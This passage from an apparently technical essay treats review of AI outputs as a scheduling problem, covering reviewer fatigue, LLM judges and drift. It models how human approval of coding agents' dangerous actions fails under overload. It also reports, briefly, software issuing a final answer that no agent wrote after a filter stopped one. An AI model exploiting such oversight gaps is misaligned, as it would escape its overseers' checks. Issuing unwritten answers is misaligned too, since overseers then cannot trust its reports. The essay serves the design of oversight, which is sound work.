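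The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one group of researchers tried seven remedies, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but this also caused more false alarms. Planting known errors in a review queue to measure accuracy might have a similar effect.

All these experiments involve searching images, and the effect may differ for errors in text or code. If it carries over, a low threshold makes reviewers less accurate by filling their queue with correct outputs. In the three-class example, 5% of reviewed outputs are wrong if the team reviews only class B, and 3% if it adds 12.6 class C reviews an hour. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of errors when reviewing class B alone. After counting waiting costs, adding class C would still be worthwhile unless the share caught fell below about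 59%. That drop would be almost as large as the one in the laboratory, where targets became 50 times rarer, so this effect alone probably doesn't justify leaving out class C.

A team may not notice when its reviewers become less accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions observe only the errors that reviewers detect. If tired reviewers catch fewer errors, the AI system can appear to have improved.

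### Planning for a tiring expert

Zhang and colleagues built FALCON, a system for *learning to defer* that takes the expert's tiredness into account. In learning to defer, an AI system either decides a case itself or hands it to a human expert. FALCON's state contains the current case and the number of cases the expert has already handled in the session. Each case handed over adds one to this number. The expert doesn't recover during a session, even while the AI system is deciding cases, but starts the next session fresh.

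The expert's accuracy first rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = base + (peak − base) ÷ [1 + e^(k(n − n₀))]

Here n is the number of cases handled, n₀ is the midpoint of the decline and k sets its steepness. With a peak of 100%, a base of 70%, k = 0.1 and n₀ = 37.5, accuracy is about 96% after 20 cases and 73% after 60.

FALCON maximises the expected number of correct decisions while keeping the expert's share of cases between two limits. For example, limits of 55% and 65% leave about 40% of cases to the AI system. During training, a multiplier on the upper limit rises whenever the expert gets too many cases, and one on the lower limit rises whenever the expert gets too few. The upper multiplier penalises the use of human time, much like λ. A neural network learns which cases to hand over, because there are far too many combinations of image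 and workload to list.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image-classification datasets with simulated experts. They scored each method by its average accuracy across all possible shares of cases left to the AI system. FALCON beat the best of four existing methods by 0.9 to 3.0 points. The next table shows how FALCON's lead on one dataset depends on the expert's pattern of tiredness, when every method trained on the same pattern.

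| Expert's pattern | FALCON | Best existing method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 | 5.0 |

FALCON also led by 2.5 to 4.6 points in tests with experts whose specific pattern was not the focus of training. Adding a memory of earlier cases to an existing method, without FALCON's planning, helped when the expert received few cases and hurt when the expert received many.

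The benefit may be smaller in review, where a tired reviewer who misses an error leaves the output as it was. On this dataset, by contrast, handing a case to a very tired expert can make the answer worse, because the expert is right only 40 to 50% of the time and the AI system is right 65% of the time. The simulation also assumes that every case is equally tiring, although a long code change surely tires a reviewer more than a short answer does.

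### What fatigue adds to the price of a review

Let q(n) be the share of errors that a reviewer catches after n earlier reviews in a shift. Suppose m more reviews will follow, each of an output with expected harm H. One extra review now moves each of the later ones a step further along the fatigue curve. The steps add up to the whole decline between now and the end of the shift, so the extra review causes an expected loss of

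H × [q(n) − q(n + m)].

If an output has expected harm h and its review takes t minutes, the review is worthwhile when

q(n) × h ≥ λt + H × [q(n) − q(n + m)],

with any congestion cost added on the right.

Suppose a reviewer shows the radiologists' decline from 78% to 66% over 100 reviews, and each later output has an expected harm of $5. Other work that doesn't tire the reviewer is worth $3 per two-minute slot. At the start of the shift, fatigue adds 12% of $5, or $0.60, to the $3 price of a review, so an output needs an expected harm of at least $3.60 ÷ 0.78 = $4.62. At the end, there are no later reviews for fatigue to affect, but the reviewer catches only 66% of errors, so the threshold is $3 ÷ 0.66 = $4.55. The threshold barely changes because the lower fatigue charge and the lower accuracy almost cancel. A team that only allowed for the reviewer's current accuracy would start the shift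 with a threshold of $3.85, which is too low.

If a break restores the reviewer's accuracy, m includes only the reviews before the break. During a warm-up, the extra term can be negative because early reviews give the reviewer practice for later ones.

Fatigue violates the assumption that outputs affect one another only by competing for reviewer time, because reviewing one output lowers the chance of catching an error in later ones. A team can still score outputs separately if they are about equally tiring to review, but it has to adjust the threshold for the reviewer's workload and the time left in the shift.

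### When sending everything to a person is less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who approves the actions of AI coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying code. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 test actions as needing approval or a block. A mix of fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score, and actions above a cut-off go to the reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%.

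| Reviews before fatigue sets in (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that sending everything to reviewers can be less safe. The figures are also specific to a test set in which two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, whereas most actions in ordinary use are harmless.

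The fatigue term explains the result. With C = 50 and all 125 actions going to review, accuracy falls from 100% at the start to 20% at the end. An early review therefore adds later harm equal to 80% of the average harm from a later action, even without counting the reviewer's time. Reviewing an early action with less than 80% of the average expected harm does more harm than good.

Turan's result also depends on the reviewer taking actions as they arrive, which is realistic when agents stop and wait for permission. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, the low-risk ones would not tire them before they reached the riskier ones. Sending everything would then be safest, since even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions.

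### When a missed error comes back

An error that escapes review may return to the same reviewer as a complaint, an incident or a repair. Suppose it takes R minutes of the reviewer's time, on top of a loss of L, while an error caught in review goes back to the AI system and takes no more of that time. For a reviewer who catches every error, review is worthwhile if p × (L + λR) ≥ λt, so the threshold becomes

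p ≥ λt ÷ (L + λR).

The threshold for class B, with a two-minute review and a loss of $100, was 3% when reviewer time was priced at $1.50 a minute. If each escaped error also takes reviewers an hour to repair, the threshold falls to 1.6%. It rises with the price of time but never exceeds t/R, the review time divided by the repair time, which is 3.3% here. Above that error probability, a review saves more reviewer time on average than it takes, so a busier team has more reason to do it.

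Repairs also make the work less predictable. Bartolucci and Vivo compare people who complete tasks themselves with people who review AI drafts. A manual task takes one hour on average, with a squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the square of the mean) of 0.10. An AI draft takes half an hour to review, and 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes and takes about 2 hours 20 minutes to repair. The AI route therefore averages only 0.85 hours per task, but its squared coefficient of variation is 1.25.

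Waiting depends on the average squared task time, so a few long repairs can lengthen waits even if all the other tasks get shorter. The next table applies the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to these figures for a team that supplies one hour of attention per hour.

| Tasks per hour | Mean wait, manual (hours) | Mean wait, AI drafts (hours) | Wait plus work, manual (hours) | Wait plus work, AI drafts (hours) |
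|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 2.74 | 2.60 |
| 0.90 | 4.95 | 3.11 | 5.95 | 3.96 |
| 1.00 | No limit | 5.42 | No limit | 6.27 |

When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, AI drafts save time on the work but make the queue longer because they add variation. Above that rate, the manual team is so close to its limit that the time saved matters more than the added variation. If the review time is fixed, sending only some of the tasks to the AI system never gives a shorter wait than the better of sending all of them or none.

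The AI route compares better on total time, which includes the work itself. It is never more than about a minute slower in this example, and it is often faster. The longer queue matters if people care mainly about when work on their task begins, but it hardly delays the finished result.

AI drafts can also keep an overloaded team's backlog from growing without limit, but only if enough tasks use them. When 1.1 tasks arrive per hour, at least 61% must use AI drafts. Above about 1.18 per hour, the backlog keeps growing even if every task uses them.

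### An automated judge before the human

A firm with too few reviewers can use an automated judge, usually a language model, to screen outputs before they reach a person. In Lin and Zhang's model, the judge either passes each output to a human reviewer, who makes no mistakes, or sends it back to an AI worker for another attempt.

In their main example, AI workers get 30% of outputs wrong. The judge rejects 10% of correct outputs and passes 20% of wrong ones, so out of 100 outputs it passes 63 correct and six wrong. People then review 69 outputs instead of 100, and 91% of those are correct instead of 70%. But the judge also sends seven correct outputs back for needless rework.

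The firm has five AI workers that each produce 20 outputs an hour, three judges that each check 30, and people who each review ten. More tasks arrive than the firm can complete. The table gives approved outputs per hour, calculated from Lin and Zhang's linear program.

| Human reviewers | Without the judge | Judge used as much as possible | Best use of the judge | Share of outputs to send to the judge |
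|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 100% |
| 7 | 49.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 92% |
| 8 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 65% |
| 9 | 63.0 | 63.7 | 67.7 | 32% |
| 10 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 0% |

With up to about six people, human time is so scarce that the judge should check everything. With slightly more people, the judges reach capacity, and the remaining outputs go straight to people. From about 7.2 people, the AI workers are also at capacity, so the firm should use the judge less even though judges are idle. With ten people, there is enough human time to review everything, and the judge only creates rework.

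Lin and Zhang derive a rule from the linear program. It sends each output to the judge at random with the calculated probability, and it limits how many tasks of each class the AI workers handle at once, which leaves room for rework. They prove that the rule approaches the best possible output as the whole system grows.

In Lin and Zhang's model, a human reviewer's comments on a rejected output can improve the next attempt. If judges and human reviewers are scarce but AI workers are not, the judge should usually check first attempts before revised ones. By Lin and Zhang's condition, this order can reverse only if AI workers get more than about 62% of first attempts wrong. It can then be better to send some first attempts straight to human reviewers for comments.

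### Why one price is no longer enough

The next table shows the value of a little more of each of the three resources, measured in approved outputs per hour of that resource.

| Human reviewers | Price of an hour of human time | Price of an hour of judge time | Price of an hour of AI-worker time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 14.0 |

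Whether to use the judge depends on the value of both human time and judge time. For every 100 outputs, the judge saves people 31 reviews, or 3.1 hours, but loses seven correct outputs. If the judge has time to spare, using it is worthwhile when an hour of human time is worth more than 7 ÷ 3.1 = 2.3 approved outputs. If the judge is busy, the human time saved must also cover the value of 3.3 hours of judge time. A team with seven people that knew only the value of human time would send every output to the judge, which doesn't have time to review them all.

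Changing prices can also reverse the order of two classes of task. Lin and Zhang compare a class with a strict judge to one with a lenient judge. AI workers get 30% of outputs wrong in both.

| Per 100 outputs checked | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews spared | 37.5 | 21.5 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Share correct among those passed | 95% | 85% |

The strict judge saves people 16 more reviews, or 1.6 hours, but loses seven more correct outputs. Scarce judge time should therefore go first to the strict-judge class if an hour of human time is worth more than 7 ÷ 1.6 = 4.4 approved outputs, and to the lenient-judge class if it is worth less.

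In Lin and Zhang's example with ten AI workers and six judges, the class the judges should check depends on the number of people, even though the tasks and judges stay the same. With up to about 13 people, the judges should check only the strict-judge class. They should check some of both the strict-judge and lenient-judge classes between 13 and 16 people, only the lenient-judge class between 16 and 20, and neither above 20.

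A Whittle index is the charge for one resource at which using it and leaving it alone are equally good. With several scarce resources, many combinations of charges meet that condition, so no single number can rank the tasks for every combination. A team can still set a charge for each resource and decide task by task whether the benefit covers the total. It has to update those charges when the shortage moves from human reviewers to judges or AI workers.

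### If faster review brings in more work

Lin and Zhang assume that the judge does not affect the arrival of new tasks. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found otherwise on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In February 2025, GitHub introduced an AI reviewer that comments on proposed changes before a human maintainer decides whether to accept them. After projects adopted it, submissions and the maintainers' workload rose sharply. Submissions from people later fell, but the increase from automated accounts lasted.

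The AI reviewer sped up the review of changes written by people, while changes from automated accounts took longer to review and merge. Most of these accounts run fixed rules for routine tasks, and those that Xu and colleagues classify as AI agents made only 1.7% of the submissions. The study therefore provides little evidence about how AI agents would respond to faster review, but it suggests that a team's arrival rate may change after the team adds an automated judge. If the judge attracts enough extra submissions, human time can remain as scarce as before.

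## Where does the Markov assumption fail in review work?

With a Markov model, a team can compute an output's index from its current state alone. In review work this can go wrong for four reasons, which need different remedies. The recorded state may leave out relevant history, or outputs may have fixed deadlines, and a fuller state deals with both problems. Many outputs may share one fault, which breaks the separate assumption that arms change independently of one another. The AI system and its users may also change, which breaks the assumption that transition probabilities stay fixed.

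### Earlier mistakes in the same task

Suppose an AI agent moves a company's records to a new database in many steps, and a person could review the output of each step. If the team records only the type of step and the agent's confidence, two steps that match on both have the same index, even if one follows a mistake and the other doesn't.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs of AI agents on software, computer-use and science tasks. A wrong step made the next one about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Agents that made a mistake went on to solve the task only 30.5% of the time.

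Suppose a step is wrong 2% of the time after a correct step and 24% of the time after a wrong one. Over a long run, 2.6% of steps are wrong. If reviews take two minutes and errors cost $100, as in class B of the three-class example, the threshold at $1.50 a minute is again 3%. A team that knows only the average error rate would review nothing, because 2.6% is below the threshold. If the team also recorded earlier mistakes, it would review each step that follows one, and each of those reviews would prevent $24 of expected loss for $3 of reviewer time.

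The team needs some sign of the earlier mistake, such as a failed test. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before its effects were visible.

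Mistakes could cluster because one leads to the next, or because some tasks are hard. Either way, an earlier mistake helps to predict later ones, but correcting it prevents them only in the first case. With the figures above, correcting one wrong step would remove about 1.28 errors on average if mistakes cause each other, and one if they don't.

A language model's earlier mistakes can cause later ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked language models to keep a running total and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect on this task, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

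In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) changed one entry in a small model's record so that its running count was 10 too high. The model carried the mistake forward in all 20 runs. When Serval put the correct count before each later message, the model returned to it within two steps in every run. A reviewer who finds such an error should therefore correct the agent's record as well as the output.

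Adding history to the state multiplies the number of states. With ten possible states per step, a model that remembers the last five steps needs 10⁵ = 100,000 states, and most of them will occur too rarely for the team to estimate what happens next. A summary of the history needs far fewer states. For example, recording the current state and whether the run has had zero, one, two, or at least three failed tests takes only 10 × 4 = 40.

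### A test on health data

Danassis, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World*, tested the Markov assumption on data from ARMMAN, the Indian health programme, using the same two states as the first field trial, engaged and not engaged. They estimated the chance of each state from the previous one to seven weeks of history and used log-likelihood to measure how well each model fitted the women's records. The fit was about 10% better with two weeks of history than with one, and up to 23% better with seven.

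The result is good evidence that the two-state model leaves out something useful, but weaker evidence that a woman's distant past affects what she does next. If some women nearly always listen and others rarely do, a long record helps to tell them apart, even if each woman follows a simple Markov process. It would then be better to add her type to the state than her full history. Models that use a longer history also tend to fit the same data better, so a fairer test would fit the models on some women and score them on others.

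Danassis and colleagues then replaced the Markov model with a neural network that predicts a woman's listening time from her last eight weeks. Their method, the *Time-series Arm Ranking Index* or TARI, makes two forecasts for each woman. One assumes a call now and none later, and the other assumes no calls at all. If u and v are the predicted numbers of weeks until she stops being engaged, with and without the call, then

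TARI = u/v,

and staff call the women with the highest values.

In a simulation based on the records of 2,252 women, with about 45 calls a week for 23 weeks, TARI prevented 90.8% more engagement drops than the Whittle index. The women listened to 16.3 more hours of messages, or about 26 seconds each. ARMMAN did not deploy TARI. When TARI called a woman whom the real programme had not called, a second forecasting model predicted her response, so the gain depends partly on the accuracy of those forecasts. TARI also used listening times in seconds, whereas the Whittle index used only the two states, so history alone may not explain the gain.

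TARI would need changes before a review team could use it. It doesn't account for staff time, so it can rank outputs but can't set a threshold. The ratio also favours short forecasts. A call that extends engagement from one week to two scores 2, while a call that extends it from ten weeks to fifteen scores only 1.5. A review team could instead take the difference between the two forecasts as the harm prevented, then divide it by the review time to get a value per minute to compare with λ.

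### When a reviewer may be wrong

A reviewer's past verdicts are also part of an output's history, but the team doesn't have to store them all. As in the treatment-adherence model, the state can be a single probability, called a *belief*. Here, it is the probability that the output contains an error.

Niño-Mora (2026), in *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback*, studies arms whose true state is hidden and whose feedback is reliable in only one direction. The paper's main example is a radio channel. A successful transmission proves that the channel is free, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is busy. Review is similar if reviewers never raise false alarms. Finding an error proves that it exists, but finding nothing leaves some doubt. If the error probability was p and a reviewer catches a share q of errors, the probability after a review that finds nothing is

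p′ = (1 − q)p ÷ (1 − qp).

With q = 80%, a clean review lowers a 10% error probability to 2.2% and a 30% probability to 7.9%. If a review takes two minutes, time is worth $1.50 a minute and a missed error loses $100, this reviewer's threshold is 3% ÷ 0.8 = 3.75%. Only the output that started at 30% is therefore worth a second review. This assumes that the second review has an 80% chance of catching an error the first one missed. If both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of errors, the second review is worth much less.

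The belief that a fault is present can also change between reviews. Suppose an AI tool writes a price list every day. On any day a hidden fault appears with probability 5%, and an existing fault disappears with probability 15%. If the belief is x today and nobody checks, it will be 0.05 + 0.8x tomorrow. A clean review lowers a belief of 25% to 6.25%. Without further reviews, it rises to 10% the next day, 13% the day after, and slowly back towards 25%. If the reviewer finds an error, the belief for the next day is 85%.

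The belief can take any value from 0 to 1, which makes indexability hard to prove. Niño-Mora proves sufficient conditions for part of that range and tests the rest numerically, finding no violation in 30,184 combinations of parameters. In 4,320 simulated problems with two types of arm, the resulting index beat a short-sighted rule and two simpler ones in 96.9% of cases. On average, its reward was about 15.5% higher than the short-sighted rule's but 14.5% below an upper bound. The gap to the bound did not shrink between 100 and 1,600 arms, so the results don't show that the index is nearly optimal.

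In this model, serving an arm doesn't change its hidden state. This assumption fits the price list if the reviewer corrects each day's errors but can't repair the tool. If the reviewer can repair the tool, the model needs different transition probabilities after a review.

### Outputs with a known deadline

The index for the machine listing assumed a constant risk of expiry, but many outputs have a known deadline. If a payment goes out at five o'clock, waiting from one until two to review it adds no risk of harm, as long as someone still reviews it before five.

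Suppose one reviewer has two outputs to review, each review takes exactly an hour, and the reviewer catches every error. A payment with an expected loss of $100 goes out in three hours. A draft email has an expected loss of $80, and a colleague may send it at any moment, at a constant rate of 0.3 per hour.

| Order | Loss prevented on the payment | Loss prevented on the email | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
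| Payment first | $100 | $44 | $144 |
| Email first | $100 | $59 | $159 |

The email should go first because the payment can safely wait. A model that assumed a constant expiry rate for the payment, with the same average of three hours to expiry, would put the payment first. So would ranking by harm prevented per hour of review ($100 for the payment against $80 for the email) and the cμ rule (33 against 24).

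A constant charge can't determine when to review the payment, because at any charge below $100 an hour, reviewing it now and reviewing it in two hours are equally good. Niño-Mora notes that a state can have an interval of such charges instead of a single index. The team needs an extra rule, such as leaving the payment until the latest safe time.

That time depends on the wait for a free reviewer. If the wait is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 minutes, allowing one hour for it keeps the chance of missing the deadline at about 5%. The payment should then join the queue two hours before it goes out, with one hour for the wait and one for the review.

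The remedy is to add the remaining time to the state. This creates many more states but few new probabilities to estimate, because the remaining time changes predictably. Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels*, use a similar state for wireless sensors, the age of the latest data received. The age rises by one each period until a transmission succeeds, then returns to one. The only unknown for each sensor is the chance that a transmission succeeds, however many ages are possible.

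### One fault in many outputs

AI outputs often violate the independence assumption that Niño-Mora notes in Whittle's model, because a fault in a shared model version, prompt or data source can cause errors in all of them at once.

Wang and colleagues examined a public collection of failed agent runs and found that, in 26 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attributed most of these failures to a different agent. A person reviewing the runs one at a time could easily have missed the common cause.

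To put a value on a shared fault, suppose an AI system writes 100 letters with a new prompt that has a 10% chance of being faulty. A faulty prompt makes 60% of the letters wrong, and a sound one makes 2% wrong. A reviewer who catches every error reads one letter.

| | Before the review | If the letter is wrong | If the letter is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the prompt is faulty | 10% | 77% | 4% |
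| Error probability of each other letter | 7.8% | 47% | 4.5% |

Each error costs $20, and each review takes $3 of reviewer time. Taken alone, each of the 100 letters has an expected loss of $1.56, so an index rule sends none of them to review. But if the first letter turns out to be wrong, the expected loss on each of the other 99 rises to $9.32, which makes them worth reviewing. Including the expected savings on those letters, the first review is worth about $47 more than it costs.

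Adding the chance of a faulty prompt to every letter's state doesn't solve this problem. Each letter would have the right error probability after the first review, but its index would still include only the harm from that letter and omit what a review reveals about the other 99. Every letter would therefore still be below the threshold before the first review.

The team can fix this by treating the prompt as the arm, with the probability that it is faulty as the state and a review of one letter as the service. If the first letter is correct, a second review is worth about $16 and a third $2, using the same calculation, which looks one review ahead. A fourth isn't worthwhile, so the team should read about three letters from each new prompt. When it finds a fault, withdrawing the prompt will often be cheaper than reading the remaining letters.

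Shared faults also undermine the theorems about large numbers of arms, which rely on chance events averaging out. If the letters were independent, a batch would nearly always contain between 2 and 14 errors. With a shared prompt, nine batches in ten contain about two errors and one in ten contains about 60. Adding more letters from the same prompt doesn't average out this difference.

### When the AI system or its users change

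A company's support chatbot may suddenly give worse answers about refunds because a supplier has updated the model. Its answers may also get worse gradually as customers learn which phrases get them a refund. In both cases, transition probabilities estimated from old records are wrong, and adding more history to each output's state doesn't correct them.

Shisher and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns Whittle indices while the transition probabilities change. It works in episodes, such as days, and repeats these steps:

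1. For each arm, it counts the changes of state over the last w episodes and ignores older records.
2. It puts a margin of error around the estimated probabilities, which is wider if there are few records or if the probabilities may have drifted since.
3. It chooses the most favourable probabilities within that margin, which encourages it to try arms it knows little about.
4. It computes the Whittle indices and serves the arms with the highest ones during the next episode.

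The length of the window depends on a *variation budget* V, the most that an arm's transition probabilities can change in total over all T episodes. The algorithm uses

w = (T/V)^(2/3).

Regret here is the reward lost relative to a planner who always knows the current probabilities, measured on Whittle's relaxed problem. Apart from logarithmic factors, each arm's total regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) × V^(1/3). If change over 1,000 days is eight times slower, so that V falls from 8 to 1, the window lengthens from 25 days to 100 and the bound on regret per day halves.

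The guarantee covers slow drift but not sudden jumps, because it assumes that no episode changes by more than V/T. With V = 8 and T = 1,000 days, the limit is 0.008 a day. If an update raises the chance of one transition from 10% to 30% and lowers another by the same amount, the change counts as 0.4, or 50 times the limit. The same change spread evenly over 50 days would stay within the limit. When a team knows about an update, it should start a new window on the release date instead of waiting for old records to drop out.

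If V is unknown, the algorithm chooses among J candidate values according to how well each has worked. Even with the best choice of J, this makes the bound grow roughly as T^0.8 instead of T^(2/3) when V is small. The theorem also requires some chance of visiting every state, both with and without service, in every episode. A single output can't meet this condition because it usually gets at most one review, so a review team would have to use types of output as the arms and keep sampling each type.

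Shisher and colleagues compared their algorithm with UCWhittle, an earlier method that assumes fixed probabilities. In simulations of wireless scheduling, some based on recorded signal strengths, the new algorithm's regret was 20 to 58% lower. Giving UCWhittle a window of random length removed only part of this difference, so the window's length seems to matter. In another simulation, the new algorithm did well even though the transition probabilities changed by 17.5 percentage points per episode, so it may tolerate faster change than the theory covers.

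### Checks on the review log

A team can check its own records for each problem. It should use outputs it picked for review at random, because a log of only the riskiest outputs is a biased sample.

To check for missing history, the team can take pairs of consecutive steps in the same recorded state and compute what Rahman and colleagues call the *stickiness ratio*, the error rate after a wrong step divided by the error rate after a correct one. The ratio should be close to 1 if the state contains all the relevant history. At the database agent's error rates, about 26 of 1,000 pairs would start with a wrong step. Around six of those would contain a second error, compared with fewer than one if history didn't matter. Steps within a run aren't independent, so the team should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs, as Serval does.

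To check for deadlines, a team can group outputs by age and calculate what share of those still in use expire within the next hour. A share that stays constant across ages supports the memoryless model, while a sharp rise at one age suggests a deadline. Outputs removed because of a review should count only until their removal. Serval applies the same method to errors. It warns that a curve of surviving runs falls over time even if the error rate is constant, so the error rate is the better guide.

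Serval also shows why the log should record every kind of error in an output, not just the most serious. In the same runs, the model's error rate in recognising repeated entries rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it, while it made no errors in its running count in 8,000 steps. An earlier scoring method gave each answer a single label, so one kind of error could hide another.

To detect shared faults, the team can compare the variance in error counts between batches with the variance expected if errors were independent. If reviewers read n outputs per batch and a share p are wrong overall, the expected variance is np(1 − p). In the example, with 20 letters from each prompt, this is 1.4, but the shared fault raises the actual variance to about 13. The team should group the log by model version, prompt and data source in turn, since any of them could be the common cause.

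To check for changing behaviour, the team can compare error rates and transition probabilities before and after each release, and month by month in case the change is gradual. Small changes are hard to detect. The team needs about 430 reviews from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the 5% significance level. It can also plant known errors in the queue to check whether the reviewers have changed instead of the AI system, for example because they are more tired.

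One problem can look like another in these checks. A faulty model version makes errors cluster within runs, which raises the stickiness ratio even if one error doesn't cause the next. A mixture of short-lived and long-lived outputs makes the expiry rate fall with age, even if each type has a constant rate, because the short-lived ones expire first. The team should therefore look for shared faults and releases first, then repeat the history and deadline checks within each model version and output type.

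## How can error rates be learned when few outputs are checked?

A threshold requires an error probability for every class of output, but a team usually learns that an output is wrong only by reviewing it. Outputs below the threshold get no review, so the team collects no evidence about them. Lykouris and Weng call this *selective sampling*. Reviews soon correct an overestimated error rate, but if the team underestimates a class's rate so badly that the class falls below the threshold, the reviews stop and the mistake can last indefinitely.

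### A class that nobody checks

In the three-class example, 5% of class B outputs are wrong and the threshold is 3%. Suppose the team believes the error rate is only 0.5%. It sends no class B outputs to review, and the reviewer spends the whole hour on class C. This prevents $90 of loss an hour instead of $114, so the mistake costs $24 an hour. The review log doesn't show the mistake because no class B outputs are being checked.

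Random reviews of class B would reveal the mistake. The table assumes that the reviewer catches every error.

| Errors the team waits to find | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding them, if the rate is 5% | Chance of finding as many if the rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 26% |
| 2 | 93 | 8% |
| 3 | 124 | 2.5% |

Finding one error in 59 reviews is weak evidence that the error rate is above 0.5%, because the team would find at least one about a quarter of the time even if the rate were 0.5%. Finding three in 124 reviews is good evidence. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the team needs 156 reviews to have the same chance of finding three.

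The 124 reviews take about four hours. If the team's belief is right, each review costs $3 of reviewer time and prevents $0.50 of loss, so the check wastes $310. If the belief is wrong, the team gains about $24 an hour afterwards. Over a 160-hour month, an early check is worthwhile if the team thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the true rate is 5%.

### Why the review log gives the wrong average

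Reviewing only the outputs above the threshold can't show how often the rest are wrong, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the rest. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs. Reviewers check all 1,000 above the threshold and find 300 errors. They also check a random 5% of the other 9,000, which is 450 outputs, and find nine errors. Of the 1,450 reviewed outputs, 309 are wrong, or 21%. But each error in the random sample represents about 20 errors among the 9,000, so the estimated total is 300 + 9 × 20 = 480 errors, or 4.8% of all outputs.

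Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that the unweighted average can stay wrong however many outputs people check. Their remedy also uses a cheap score from an AI judge. If F is the judge's score for an output, Y is the human verdict and π is the probability that the output was chosen for a check, the corrected score is

F + (Y − F)/π

for a checked output and F for any other. The average of these scores is correct on average, even if the judge is biased. The judge's scores alone are not enough. Ao and colleagues construct two cases in which a judge gives the same scores but a different AI system is best, so any choice based only on the scores is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

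For the method to work, every output must have a known, nonzero probability of being checked. Very low probabilities make the estimate unstable. In the example, random variation in the nine errors typically moves the estimate by about 0.6 percentage points either way.

### Where optimism works and where it fails

Bandit algorithms often handle missing evidence with *optimism*, which means assuming that an untried option is as good as the evidence allows. For reviews, this means assuming the highest plausible benefit, and so the highest plausible error rate. If nobody has reviewed class B, its error rate could be anything, so the class goes to review. The team could be 95% confident that the rate is below 3% only after 99 reviews without an error. If the true rate were 5%, 99 reviews would all be error-free less than 1% of the time. Optimism therefore prevents the class B mistake if there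 is time for the reviews.

Lykouris and Weng show how using optimistic estimates of losses can fail when reviewers are scarce. They substitute these estimates for the known losses in BACID, their queue-based admission rule, and simulate a platform with text posts and videos for 100,000 periods.

| | Text posts | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are harmful | 50% | 95% |
| Lifetime in periods | 10,000 | 1,000 |
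| New posts per period, first 5,000 periods | 1 | 0 |
| New posts per period, afterwards | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A harmful post scores +1 and a benign one −1, and the reviewers finish half a post per period on average. Text posts live ten times as long as videos, so reviewing a text post seems more valuable. Under the algorithm's formulas, the text queue can grow to at least 36 posts, while the video queue never holds more than eight. Text and video posts take equally long to review, so the reviewers always work on the longer queue. Text posts also arrive faster than the reviewers can check them, so the reviewers never get to a video.

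Without any reviews, the algorithm estimates the average harm of a video as zero and keeps every video on the platform. This adds about 360 units of harm per period compared with removing them all. A few reviews would have improved the decision for every later video, but the optimistic rule counts only the benefit to the video under review.

### A separate queue for learning

Lykouris and Weng's learning algorithm, OLBACID, adds reviews whose purpose is to improve the default decision. When a post arrives, it works as follows:

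1. It estimates the average harm score for posts of that type, with a margin of error of σ√(8 ln t ÷ n), where n is the number of reviews of that type, t is the current period and σ measures how much scores vary.
2. It removes the post if the estimate is above zero and keeps it otherwise.
3. If the range of plausible averages extends below −γ and above γ, the right default is still unclear. The algorithm then puts the post in a separate label queue, unless that queue already holds a post.
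4. If the post doesn't enter the label queue, the algorithm applies BACID's admission rule with an optimistic estimate of the loss.
5. A post in the label queue always gets the next review, which Lykouris and Weng call *forced scheduling*. If that queue is empty, the reviewers follow BACID's usual order.

The cut-off γ is 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime. The label queue holds only one post so that learning can't fill up the main queue.

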